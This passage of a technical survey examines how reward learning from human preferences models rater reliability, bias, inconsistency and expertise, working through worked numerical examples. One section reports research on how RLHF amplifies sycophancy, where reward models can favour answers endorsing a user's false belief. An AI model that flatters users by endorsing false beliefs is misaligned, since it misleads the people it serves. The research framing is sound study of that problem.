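2. Keep the rewards fixed and set each rater's β to Σd / (2·Σw·d²), with both sums over that rater's comparisons.
3. Keep the βs fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the rewards.
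4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then return to step 1.

As an example of step 2, suppose the rewards are held fixed and a rater picks the better option in 75 of 100 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1. Starting from β = 1, the estimate rises to 1.08 after one round and 1.10 after two, which is the log-odds of a 75% probability.

To settle the scale, the algorithm also shifts the rewards to an average of 0 and rescales them to a mean square of 1, changing the βs to compensate. The sign is still undetermined, because Shejole and colleagues allow negative βs for raters who tend to pick the worse option, and reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Determining the sign requires a further assumption, such as that most raters do better than chance.

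Shejole and colleagues prove that steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm end close to the best solution for the current weights, but the theorem as stated applies only to rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. Two rewards in that range differ by at most 0.2, so a rater with β = 1 would pick the better option at most 55% of the time. For the algorithm as a whole, they prove only that it converges to a stationary point of the likelihood, which may not be the best fit.

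They tested it on two crowdsourced datasets with known right answers. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly.

| Task | Comparisons per rater | Bradley–Terry, same β for all | Crowd-BT | Shejole and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older face | 61 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
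| Harder passage | 19 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The gain on faces is tiny, probably because the dataset's creators had already removed people who failed easy gold-standard questions. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers, who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately reversed their answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44% of raters, the plain Bradley–Terry model got substantially worse, and the methods with a separate β for each rater did best. Estimating each rater's reliability seems most useful when nobody has screened the raters. In simulations without adversarial raters, its advantage disappeared when comparisons were sparse.

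### Predicting β from a rater's profile

When each person makes only a few comparisons, a learner can pool information across similar people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β a function of what is known about the rater:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here x is the rater's profile (such as age and education), ψ₀ and ψ turn it into numbers, and γ is a list of coefficients to estimate. Leaving the term ψ₀ without an adjustable coefficient fixes the scale.

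The reward is also a weighted sum of features, which a language model extracts from the prompt and answer. Fitting both sets of weights at once is hard because the likelihood contains their product, but with either set fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore use alternating gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step to improve the reward weights and then one to improve γ. They prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the true values, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. The update formulas printed in the paper omit ψ₀, presumably by mistake, since the proof that the weights are identifiable depends on it.

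They applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers. Turning the scores for each opening prompt into pairs gave 42,306 comparisons. Compared with the baseline group for each trait, estimated β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.009 higher for fluent English speakers. It was 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used a language model.

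Liu, Lu and Sun report that all these effects are statistically significant, but their confidence intervals look too narrow. The method treats the 42,306 comparisons as independent, although each person supplied about 28 of them. Evidence about the effect of age depends mostly on how many people of each age took part, so asking the same person more questions adds little. The method also gives two people with the same profile the same β, even if one clicks at random.

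### Shrinking noisy estimates towards the average

Shrinkage is a compromise between a separate estimate for each person and a single estimate for everyone. The estimate for each rater becomes

ω × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average over raters), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. Suppose the average β is 1, τ² is 0.25, and a rater's own data give an estimate of 2. If V is also 0.25, ω is a half and the estimate shrinks to 1.5. With a fifth of the data, V rises to 1.25 and the estimate shrinks to 1.17. The less a learner knows about someone, the more it relies on the average.

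Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to the scores in PRISM, which run from 0 to 100. Some people use the whole scale and others rarely go below 60. Raj first trained a shared reward model and then described each rater by a straight line:

score = a × (reward) + b + error.

The slope a is the number of points by which the rater's score rises for each unit of reward, and the offset b is the score the rater gives an answer with a reward of 0. (Raj writes β for b, but this β is unrelated to rationality.) PEBS fits a line to each rater's scores and estimates τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted values. It then shrinks each slope and each offset towards the average.

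Across 1,394 raters, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a new score by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with a single line for all raters to 23.3. Most of that improvement didn't need shrinkage, because fitting a separate line for each rater without shrinkage already reduced the error to 23.7. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers, and that part can only come from learning how generous each rater is on average.

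The model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the adjustment to each rater's scale. When the slope a is positive, the adjustment cannot change which of two answers scores higher, because a·r(A) + b is greater than a·r(B) + b exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). Only a negative slope could reverse the order, and after shrinkage just one rater had one, with no effect on the measured accuracy.

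PEBS corrects for how people use a rating scale, not for how noisy their choices are. One rater might give every good answer 90 and every poor one 80. Another might give them 60 and 20 on average, but vary so much that the poor answer often scores higher. The second rater has the steeper slope but the lower β. The closest thing to β in this model would be the slope divided by the size of the rater's errors. The shrinkage formula would work just as well for βs, and the bell-curve prior that Shejole and colleagues place on their βs has a similar effect.

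### Deciding whom to ask

A learner can use estimates of β to interpret each choice correctly, exclude spammers, and decide which rater should answer the next question. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found that asking the rater with the highest β is often not the best policy.

Suppose a learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. A rater with β = 4 picks A 98% of the time if the gap is 1 and practically always if it is 3, so the rater's choice barely helps the learner tell the two gaps apart. A rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. If the two gaps are equally likely beforehand, one choice by the less consistent rater provides about eight times as much information about the gap. The more consistent rater is more useful when the learner doesn't know which option is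 better.

In Barnett and colleagues' method, the learner calculates the posterior that each of the two possible answers to the next question would produce for each rater. It averages the expected error of each rater's two posteriors and asks the rater with the lowest average. In a simulation, the learner estimated how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness matter in a restaurant by asking 100 questions, choosing among 21 raters with βs from 0 to 4. This method did better than always asking the most consistent rater, asking one at random, or always asking the rater with β = 1. On average, the learner started with high-β raters to find out which restaurants were better, then moved to raters with lower βs to find out by how much.

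Once the learner has a rough estimate of the reward gap between two options, the most informative rater is the one for whom β times the gap is about 2.4. That rater would pick the better option about 92% of the time, the same figure as in calibration. The most informative rater therefore has a β of about 2.4 for a gap of 1 and about 0.8 for a gap of 3.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every β exactly. This matters because the learner can infer the size of a gap from a rater's mistakes only if it knows how error-prone the rater is. Joint estimation gives only the ratios between βs, so a learner that relies on it can learn that one gap is twice another, but not how large either is. The best rater depends on the gap, so it also makes sense to choose the question and the rater together, as the method in *Dual Active Learning* does.

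### When disagreement looks like noise

All the methods that work without calibration assume that raters share a reward. If they don't, a perfectly consistent rater can look unreliable. For example, suppose Cara always prefers the shorter answer, while everyone else prefers the more thorough one, and the shorter answer is also the more thorough one in 60 of 100 pairs. If the reward gap in every pair is 1, the learner estimates Cara's β as log(60/40), or 0.41, and gives her choices little weight, although she always chose the answer she preferred. If the two preferences agreed in only 40 of the 100 pairs, her β would be −0.41, and the learner would treat each of her choices as evidence that the answer she rejected was better.

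Allowing negative βs can turn a divided group into an apparent consensus. Suppose 60 people prefer formal answers and 40 prefer casual ones, each with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 2. Formal answers win 58% of the pooled comparisons, which shows that opinion is split. A learner that allows negative βs can fit the data perfectly by giving the 40 dissenters a β of −2. It then becomes as confident that formal answers are better as if all 100 people had agreed. Shejole and colleagues call raters with negative βs adversarial, and some crowdworkers no doubt are, but the comparisons alone don't show whether a rater is sabotaging the data or sincerely disagrees.

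The same doubt applies to the PRISM results. Older participants may have a higher estimated β because they are more careful, or because their tastes happen to be closer to the reward the model learned from everyone. Joint estimation's success on judgments of age or reading level doesn't show that it is safe for matters of taste. Questions about age and reading level have right answers, so disagreeing with those answers is an error. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that statisticians first have to decide what they want to estimate: an average reward, one for each subgroup or person, or some robust combination.

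Repeated questions are the simplest way to separate noise from disagreement. If a rater picks an option with probability p and answers independently each time, the two answers to a repeated question match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a noisy rater with p = 0.6, that is 52%. Cara's answers would always match. Ten repeated questions would be enough to tell them apart, because the noisy rater would match on all ten only about once in 700 attempts. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers, and should swap the positions of the two options, because someone who always clicks the left option would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

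Calibration tasks also help distinguish Cara from a careless rater. Cara would do well if an experimenter asked her to pick the more thorough answer, but a careless rater would do badly whatever the goal. A learner can also fit a separate reward to each rater's choices and check whether it predicts that person's other choices. It would for Cara, but not for someone who answers at random. With enough answers per pair, the learner can also compare the ratio of two raters' log-odds across pairs. If the raters differ only in β, the ratio should be the same for every pair. A ratio that varies suggests they differ in some other way, but it could also mean that a rater's β changes from question to question.

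None of these checks proves that a consistent choice reflects what the rater values. A rater who always picks the longer answer because reading both is tedious would pass the repeated-question test as easily as Cara does.

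## Whether rationality belongs to the rater, the question or the kind of feedback

A doctor may judge medical answers well and computer code badly. A single β per rater can't express this, so Liu and colleagues call the assumption restrictive. The table shows some alternatives, where g is the reward gap between options A and B. The last column counts the coefficients in a project with 100 raters, 1,000 questions from 10 subject categories, and three kinds of feedback.

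| β depends on | Log-odds of choosing A over B | Number of βs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | β·g | 1 |
| the kind of feedback, k | β(k)·g | 3 |
| the rater, j | β(j)·g | 100 |
| the question, q | β(q)·g | 1,000 |
| the rater and the category, c | β(j, c)·g | 1,000 |
| the rater and the question | β(j, q)·g | 100,000 |

### Demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops

Ghosal and colleagues argue for a separate β for each kind of feedback, because some kinds are harder to give than others. Demonstrating a route requires planning and steering, while comparing two finished routes only requires judging the results, so someone who misunderstands the controls can still compare routes well. In the model for emergency stops, the person sees the robot's planned route in advance, and the probability of stopping after step t is proportional to exp(β × the reward collected up to t).

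Ghosal and colleagues simulated raters who had the same β for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations, which let the rater choose from every possible route, were the most informative at high β, but comparisons between just two routes were more informative than demonstrations at low β.

A small example shows why. A robot knows that a person wants one of four particular books on a shelf of 20. The wanted book has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. In a demonstration, the person takes a book from the shelf. In a comparison, the robot holds up two of the four candidates and asks which is better. The table gives the average information, in bits, from each kind of feedback. The robot needs two bits to identify the wanted book, because the four candidates are equally likely.

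| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 bits | 0.080 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 1, the person takes one of the 16 irrelevant books 74% of the time, which gives the robot no information. A comparison excludes those books, but half the time the robot holds up two books the person doesn't want, and the person picks at random. At β = 5, these uninformative comparisons matter more than the irrelevant books, because the person takes the right book from the shelf 89% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a similar toy case, in which demonstrations become better than comparisons at a β of about 1.

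A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, once to pick the question and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these two uses in a simulation where the rater's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. They compared four learners, which used either the true values or a default of 1 at each step. Using the true values was particularly important for picking the question.

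The book example, with only the four candidates on the shelf, suggests why. A learner that assumes β = 1 for everything expects 0.17 bits from a demonstration and 0.08 from a comparison, so it chooses a demonstration. With the true βs, that demonstration provides about 0.001 bits and a comparison would have provided 0.5. Interpreting the demonstration with the correct β doesn't help, because it contains almost no information. A learner that requests comparisons but interprets them with β = 1 is only less confident in them than it should be.

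In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the default overestimated every β. Here the β used to interpret feedback had a large effect. The default learner probably still chose demonstrations, and its main error was to give them too much weight.

These results count against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons, at least for people who demonstrate badly. But Ghosal and colleagues measured information per question, and they acknowledge that they left out time and effort. A comparison may take a few seconds and a demonstration much longer.

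### Expertise

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the rater and on both of the clips that the rater compares. Each simulated rater has a speciality, and β falls along a bell curve as the clips move away from it:

β(j, q) = exp(−(distance of the two clips from rater j's speciality)²).

The printed formula lacks the minus sign, presumably by mistake. If the two clips belong to different specialities, every rater has a low β for that pair.

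They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four such raters, using an existing algorithm called PEBBLE. In a walking task, picking raters at random gave an average score of 259 out of a possible 1,000. Always asking the rater with the highest β for each pair raised the average to 890. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the average rose from 396 to 756. However, each method had only five runs and the standard deviations were above 330, so this difference could be due to chance.

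Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried choosing pairs of similar clips to avoid questions that no rater could judge. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the learner gets little information from similar clips.

The method that picks the best rater needs to know every β, but a learner working with real people would not know them. The experiment therefore estimates how much knowing raters' expertise could help, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave open how to acquire that knowledge. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a coarser model with one β for each rater in each category, such as law or mathematics. Its main theory also treats these βs as known, though the paper suggests estimating them from past choices.

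### Difficulty

A question can be difficult because the options are almost equally good, which the Boltzmann rule already allows for. A question needs a lower β only when one option is much better but the difference is hard to see, for example when one of two answers contains a false claim that takes an hour to check.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater can be expected to judge each comparison. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

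Suppose that accurate answers beat inaccurate ones 88% of the time when the facts are easy to check and 55% of the time when they are hard to check. If half the comparisons are of each type, accurate answers win 71.5% of the time overall, and a learner that assumes β = 1 for every comparison infers a reward gap of 0.92. A learner that assumes β = 1 for the easy comparisons and β = 0.1 for the hard ones infers a reward gap of 2 from each type.

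The second learner needs an independent reason to use 0.1, because the raters' 55% could also mean that they noticed the errors in the hard comparisons and didn't much mind them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* mentions clicks, time spent and a model's predictions as ways to estimate difficulty. It criticizes such methods for rating the overall situation instead of the particular answers, and says nobody has tested whether they reduce cognitive bias. Its own method lowers β for comparisons that seem biased.

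Disagreement between raters is another possible sign of difficulty. Huang, Zong and colleagues criticize methods such as DPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* for typically treating pairs with high disagreement just like unanimous ones, and propose a method that accounts for reliability. Keeping every vote would solve part of the problem without a new coefficient. If nine raters split 5 to 4, the log-odds are 0.22, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model infers a small gap. A dataset that records only the majority's answer loses this information, because a 5–4 split looks the same as 9–0.

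### Temperatures for groups with different values

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, sort judgments into groups that express similar values and learn a temperature u for each group, so the log-odds are g/u. The groups can consist of judgments instead of people, so one person's judgments on different questions may fall into different groups. A judgment that expresses several values gets the average of their temperatures.

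On HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, the method ordered 64% of test pairs correctly, compared with 61% for a model that ignored the groups and 63% for one with a separate output layer for each group. The method's predicted probabilities also closely matched the observed frequencies within each group.

A group's temperature doesn't measure how careful its judgments are, because the method also lets the reward vary between groups. Within each group, the effect of temperature therefore can't be distinguished from the effect of reward scale.

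### What extra coefficients cost

PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations, has about 28 comparisons per rater. Splitting them among ten categories leaves about three for estimating each β. A rater with β = 1 who faces gaps of 1 gets all three right 39% of the time, and then no finite β fits best. At this rate, the 100 raters in the first table would make 2,800 comparisons, far too few to estimate 100,000 coefficients.

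More data doesn't solve the problem if every question has its own β. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. With one β for all three questions, the first two results imply that raters should prefer A to C 94% of the time, so the observed 60% is strong evidence that the model is wrong. If the third question has its own β, the learner can set it to 0.15, keep the other two at 1, and fit all three results perfectly.

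Any other reward that ranks A above B and B above C would fit just as well, whether its gaps are 1 or 100, so the choices reveal only the order of the options. If βs can also be negative, the choices don't reveal even the order, because any reward that gives the three options different values can fit any set of percentages strictly between 0 and 100.

A learner can avoid this by restricting β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's bell curve, for example, gives similar questions similar βs. Adding calibration tasks in each category or shrinking each β towards the rater's average would also help. The extension that needs the least data is one β for each kind of feedback, which a learner can calibrate on a few dozen queries.

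*RE-PO* (2025) estimates reliability separately for each label. It alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and retraining the language model with those probabilities as weights. In a simple version of this calculation, if a rater is right 80% of the time and the current model gives A a 90% chance of being better than B, a vote for A has a 97% probability of being correct and a vote for B has a 31% probability. This weighting helps if the model is right about A, but if the model has learned an error that many raters share, the method will give less weight to the votes that could correct it.

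### People who disagree with themselves

The same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in PRISM. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical prompts and answers, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

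PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, includes three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where identical content received scores at least 15 points apart. They attribute 25 of them to "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion. A non-attitude is different from a low β. Log-odds of zero can mean that either β or the reward gap is zero, and a person who scores greetings at random may be very careful about medical advice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore doubt that richer noise models are enough, and suggest excluding such answers or giving them less weight.

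They also tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables predict inconsistency. These variables explained little or none of the variation, although small effects remain possible. Some people might still be persistently inconsistent for reasons that these variables don't capture. Liu, Lu and Sun found a higher β among people aged 55 to 64 in PRISM, but their β measures how closely someone follows a shared reward, not how often they agree with themselves.

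In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency won't average out like random noise. Part of this relationship may come from the limits of the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

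### Raters under strain

Tiredness or distress could also change how someone judges. If a rater's β falls from 2 to 1 during a long shift, they pick the better of two options whose rewards differ by 1 73% of the time, down from 88%. They still pick each of two equally good options half the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that strain may instead change the reward itself, so that raters start to favour a particular kind of answer.

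Their model assumes that strain affects a fraction f of judgments and raises the probability of choosing A by δ. The overall probability of choosing A then rises by f·δ. They work through the consequences with illustrative numbers:

1. Strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the probability of choosing A by 15 percentage points in those.
2. If the options are otherwise equally good, A wins 53% of all comparisons instead of 50%.
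3. The learned reward gap rises from 0 to log(53/47), or 0.12.
4. Training under a KL penalty with weight λ multiplies the odds of producing A by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, that is a factor of 3.3.

Hiring more raters would not remove this shift. The shift could also be hard to measure if raters share working conditions. If raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

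The model and its numbers are a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high workloads and little support. They cite little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain changed those people's choices.

They predict that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. They propose auditing published models for this style, especially in replies to people in distress. Finding it would be weak evidence for their prediction, because a company may have trained its model to comfort people on purpose. Records of each rater's choices over time would allow a better test. If strain matters, a rater's choices should drift during a session as distressing prompts accumulate, even after accounting for topic, model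 version and instructions.

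## Random noise and systematic bias

A tired rater who clicks carelessly adds random noise to the data. A strained rater who keeps leaning towards comforting answers adds systematic bias. To define the two exactly, suppose a rater compares options A and B, and A is truly better by g. On any one occasion the rater perceives a gap of

g + b + e.

Systematic bias is b, the average error on this question, which stays the same however often the rater answers it. Random noise is e, which varies from one occasion to the next and averages zero. The Boltzmann choice rule is the special case in which b is zero on every question and e follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β. When b isn't zero, the log-odds of choosing A become

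β(g + b).

More comparisons of A and B give a more precise estimate of g + b, but they can't separate b from g.

Biases that differ between raters can behave like noise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the effects of a rater's state tend to average out when those effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not when they persistently lean one way. Suppose A is better by 1, and half the raters overrate A by 2 while the other half overrate B by 2. At β = 1, the first half choose A 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so A wins 61% of the pooled comparisons and the learner infers a gap of 0.45. The inferred gap has the right sign but is too small, and more data won't correct it.

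### When β can absorb a bias

A learner that ignores bias assumes log-odds of β′·g, where β′ is the coefficient it uses and g is the true gap. This matches the rater's real log-odds only if β(g + b) = β′·g on every question, so g + b, the gap the rater acts on, must always be the same positive multiple c of the true gap. The learner can then account for the bias by setting β′ = c·β. For example, a rater with β = 2 who perceives every gap as half its true size chooses with the same probabilities as an unbiased rater with β = 1.

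The condition rarely holds, because it requires the error b to be proportional to the reward gap. Suppose an answer's reward is its accuracy plus its politeness, but raters give politeness double weight when they choose. The table shows four pairs of answers in which A's reward is higher by 1.

| A's lead in accuracy | A's lead in politeness | True gap | Gap the rater acts on | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
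| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

No single β fits all four pairs. For the second pair, a learner using the rater's true β would only overestimate the gap, but for the last pair it would rank the wrong answer higher.

A simple test is to give raters two equally good answers. Here g is zero, so the condition requires b to be zero too, and raters should split evenly. If they reliably favour the longer answer, no value of β can explain it.

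In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied a broad family of raters for whom the appeal of an option x is f(x)·u(x) + h(x). Here u(x) serves as the reward, f(x) is a positive multiplier and h(x) is an extra attraction. They proved that a learner can recover u if it assumes the same f and h as the rater. A learner that uses the plain Boltzmann rule can recover u only if f and h are the same for every option, unless their effects happen to cancel.

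Pooling raters with different tastes can also mislead a learner, even if none of them is biased. In an example from the same paper, one rater likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the learner serves lukewarm coffee, which neither wants.

### When length outweighs quality

Suppose a longer answer's true reward is 1 lower than a shorter one's, but its length adds 2 to the reward raters perceive. Raters then act as if the longer answer were better by 1, and at β = 1 they choose it 73% of the time.

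A learner starts undecided between "the shorter answer is better by 1" and "the longer answer is better by 1". The table shows the probability the learner gives to the wrong hypothesis if raters choose the longer answer in exactly 73% of comparisons.

| Assumed β | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 99% | over 99.9% |
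| 0.1 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Every positive β leads to the same wrong ranking, though a low β takes more data to reach it. Setting β to 0 avoids the mistake by ignoring the data and keeping the prior. That can be the better choice, since Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming rationality can lead to worse inferences than keeping the prior. More consistent raters with the same bias would make the problem worse, because with a β of 3 they would choose the longer answer 95% of the time. A negative β would correct the ranking for this pair but reverse it for pairs of equal length, which the same raters judge correctly.

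Real length effects seem to be smaller and less regular. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias towards longer answers, with chosen answers slightly longer on average than rejected ones. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the lengths differed moderately, but the shorter one when they differed greatly. A bias that changes direction is even harder to represent with one coefficient.

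Agreement with the user can have the same effect as length. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. They pair answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it, and define rater bias as the average log-odds of preferring the endorsement. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly and has unlimited data, the sign of this average determines which kind of answer gets the higher average reward. If the fit is imperfect, the sign determines this only when the bias is large enough to outweigh the fitting error.

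The average log-odds can be negative for a category that wins most of its comparisons. Suppose we compare one correction with ten endorsements. Nine of the endorsements beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Endorsements win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction.

Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers per prompt that endorsed a false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements had the higher average reward. When they generated several answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, increasing the number of answers led to more endorsements on those prompts and fewer on the others. This is only indirect evidence about raters, since a reward model can also score endorsements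 higher because it fails to recognise the correct answer.

### Simulated demonstrators with known biases

Can fitting β still help when the errors are systematic? Ghosal and colleagues tested this in their gridworld of coloured tiles. They gave simulated people a biased way of calculating the value of each action, and then had them follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 on those biased values. There were three biases:

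- **Myopia.** The person uses a discount factor that is too low, so distant rewards count for too little.
- **Extremal bias.** The person focuses on the most intense moment of an experience. At the strongest setting, only the highest reward along the route matters.
- **Optimism or pessimism.** The person misjudges the chances of good and bad outcomes. The simulation multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × its value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 3, an outcome worth 1 that has a 10% chance seems to have a 69% chance if the alternative is worth 0. Negative values of τ produce pessimism.

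The default and fitted learners were the same as before, but the third learner was now given the exact form of the bias. With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias. It did not help with optimism, where regret rose as τ moved away from zero. Even when fitting helped, regret often remained much higher than with the correct model. When Ghosal and colleagues combined moderate myopia with moderate extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the fitted and correct models may have been equally good here.

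Results also depended on the kind of feedback. Fitting β substantially improved learning from myopic comparisons, though only over the limited range of discount factors where the correct model worked well. For myopic emergency stops, the improvement was slight and not significant.

Fitting β probably helps with myopia because myopia partly resembles a change in the scale of rewards. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the person uses 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for 0.17 times what it should. If every reward were three steps away, multiplying β by 0.17 would account for the bias exactly. But for rewards one step away the right multiple is 0.56, so a single coefficient can only approximate both.

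Fitting β can also help by making the learner less confident. Suppose length misleads the raters from the earlier example on a quarter of the calibration questions, the other questions each have answers of equal length, and all the true gaps are 1. The raters then pick the better answer 62% of the time overall, so the fitted β is 0.47. A learner that would otherwise have assumed β = 1 now gives every choice about half as much weight, which limits the damage from the biased choices but also wastes information from the sound ones.

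### Two diagnostics

Ghosal and colleagues used two measurements to investigate when fitting works. They made both in the limit of unlimited data.

One measure was how much the fitted β varied between reward functions, since a calibrated β has to carry over to the reward that the learner infers. The variation was low for myopia and higher for optimism, which matches the regret results. But it was also low for extremal bias at every strength, including strengths where fitting β did noticeably worse than using the correct model.

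The other measurement was the KL divergence between the biased person's policy and the policies of Boltzmann-rational people with many different rewards. If at least one divergence is small, the Boltzmann rule can imitate the biased behaviour. Some were small for myopia, but all were large for extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = 40 or −40), so the rule could not reproduce that behaviour with any of the rewards.

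A learner can match the behaviour closely and still fail to find the true reward. When the myopic person's discount factor was only 0.1, β hardly varied and the divergences were close to zero, yet the learner with a fitted β still did worse than the one with the correct model. Nearly all the candidate rewards matched the behaviour equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one from the data. With extreme optimism, all the candidates fitted about equally badly. With extremal bias, the learner with a fitted β did almost as well as the one with the correct model when the divergences were well spread out.

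In the length example, a Boltzmann model that rates the longer answer higher by 1 predicts the 73% exactly. Its divergence from the raters' choices is zero even though it ranks the two answers backwards, so checking whether a rater model predicts choices well is not enough to detect this kind of bias.

A developer can check how much β varies by giving raters several calibration tasks with different goals. The divergence measurement is harder to use because it requires a good estimate of the biased person's whole policy.

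### Lowering β for choices that look biased

A learner can also lower β only for the choices that look biased. Horter and colleagues proposed this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* in May 2026. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient for that comparison is then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

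where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which is close to an on–off switch. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05.

The main experiment used CogBias, a dataset of about 30,000 decision problems designed to reveal cognitive biases in language models. A smaller experiment used BRU, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions. A typical problem of this kind is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. After reading that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

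Horter and colleagues turned each problem into a choice between the correct answer and an answer that reflects the bias. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from human raters. Three labels preferred the biased answer for every one that preferred the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to tune a language model. The table shows how often the tuned models correctly answered CogBias problems that they had not seen in training.

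| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β = 1 | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model was right 42.4% of the time before any tuning. With three biased labels per correct one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 gave an accuracy of around 1.7%, and random values did about as badly. On BRU, the adjusted β gave 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for the other settings. Its advantage over the untuned model was not statistically significant, because BRU had only 21 test questions. Adjusting β also helped a second language model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on CogBias rose from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, barely changed.

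### Why the adjustment works

For a single question, let d be the learned reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. Give the correct label a coefficient β₁ and each of the three biased labels a coefficient β₂. Maximum likelihood then minimises

log(1 + exp(−β₁·d)) + 3·log(1 + exp(β₂·d)).

The slope of this expression at d = 0 is (3β₂ − β₁)/2. Because the expression is convex, the best d is positive only if this slope is negative, which requires β₁ > 3β₂.

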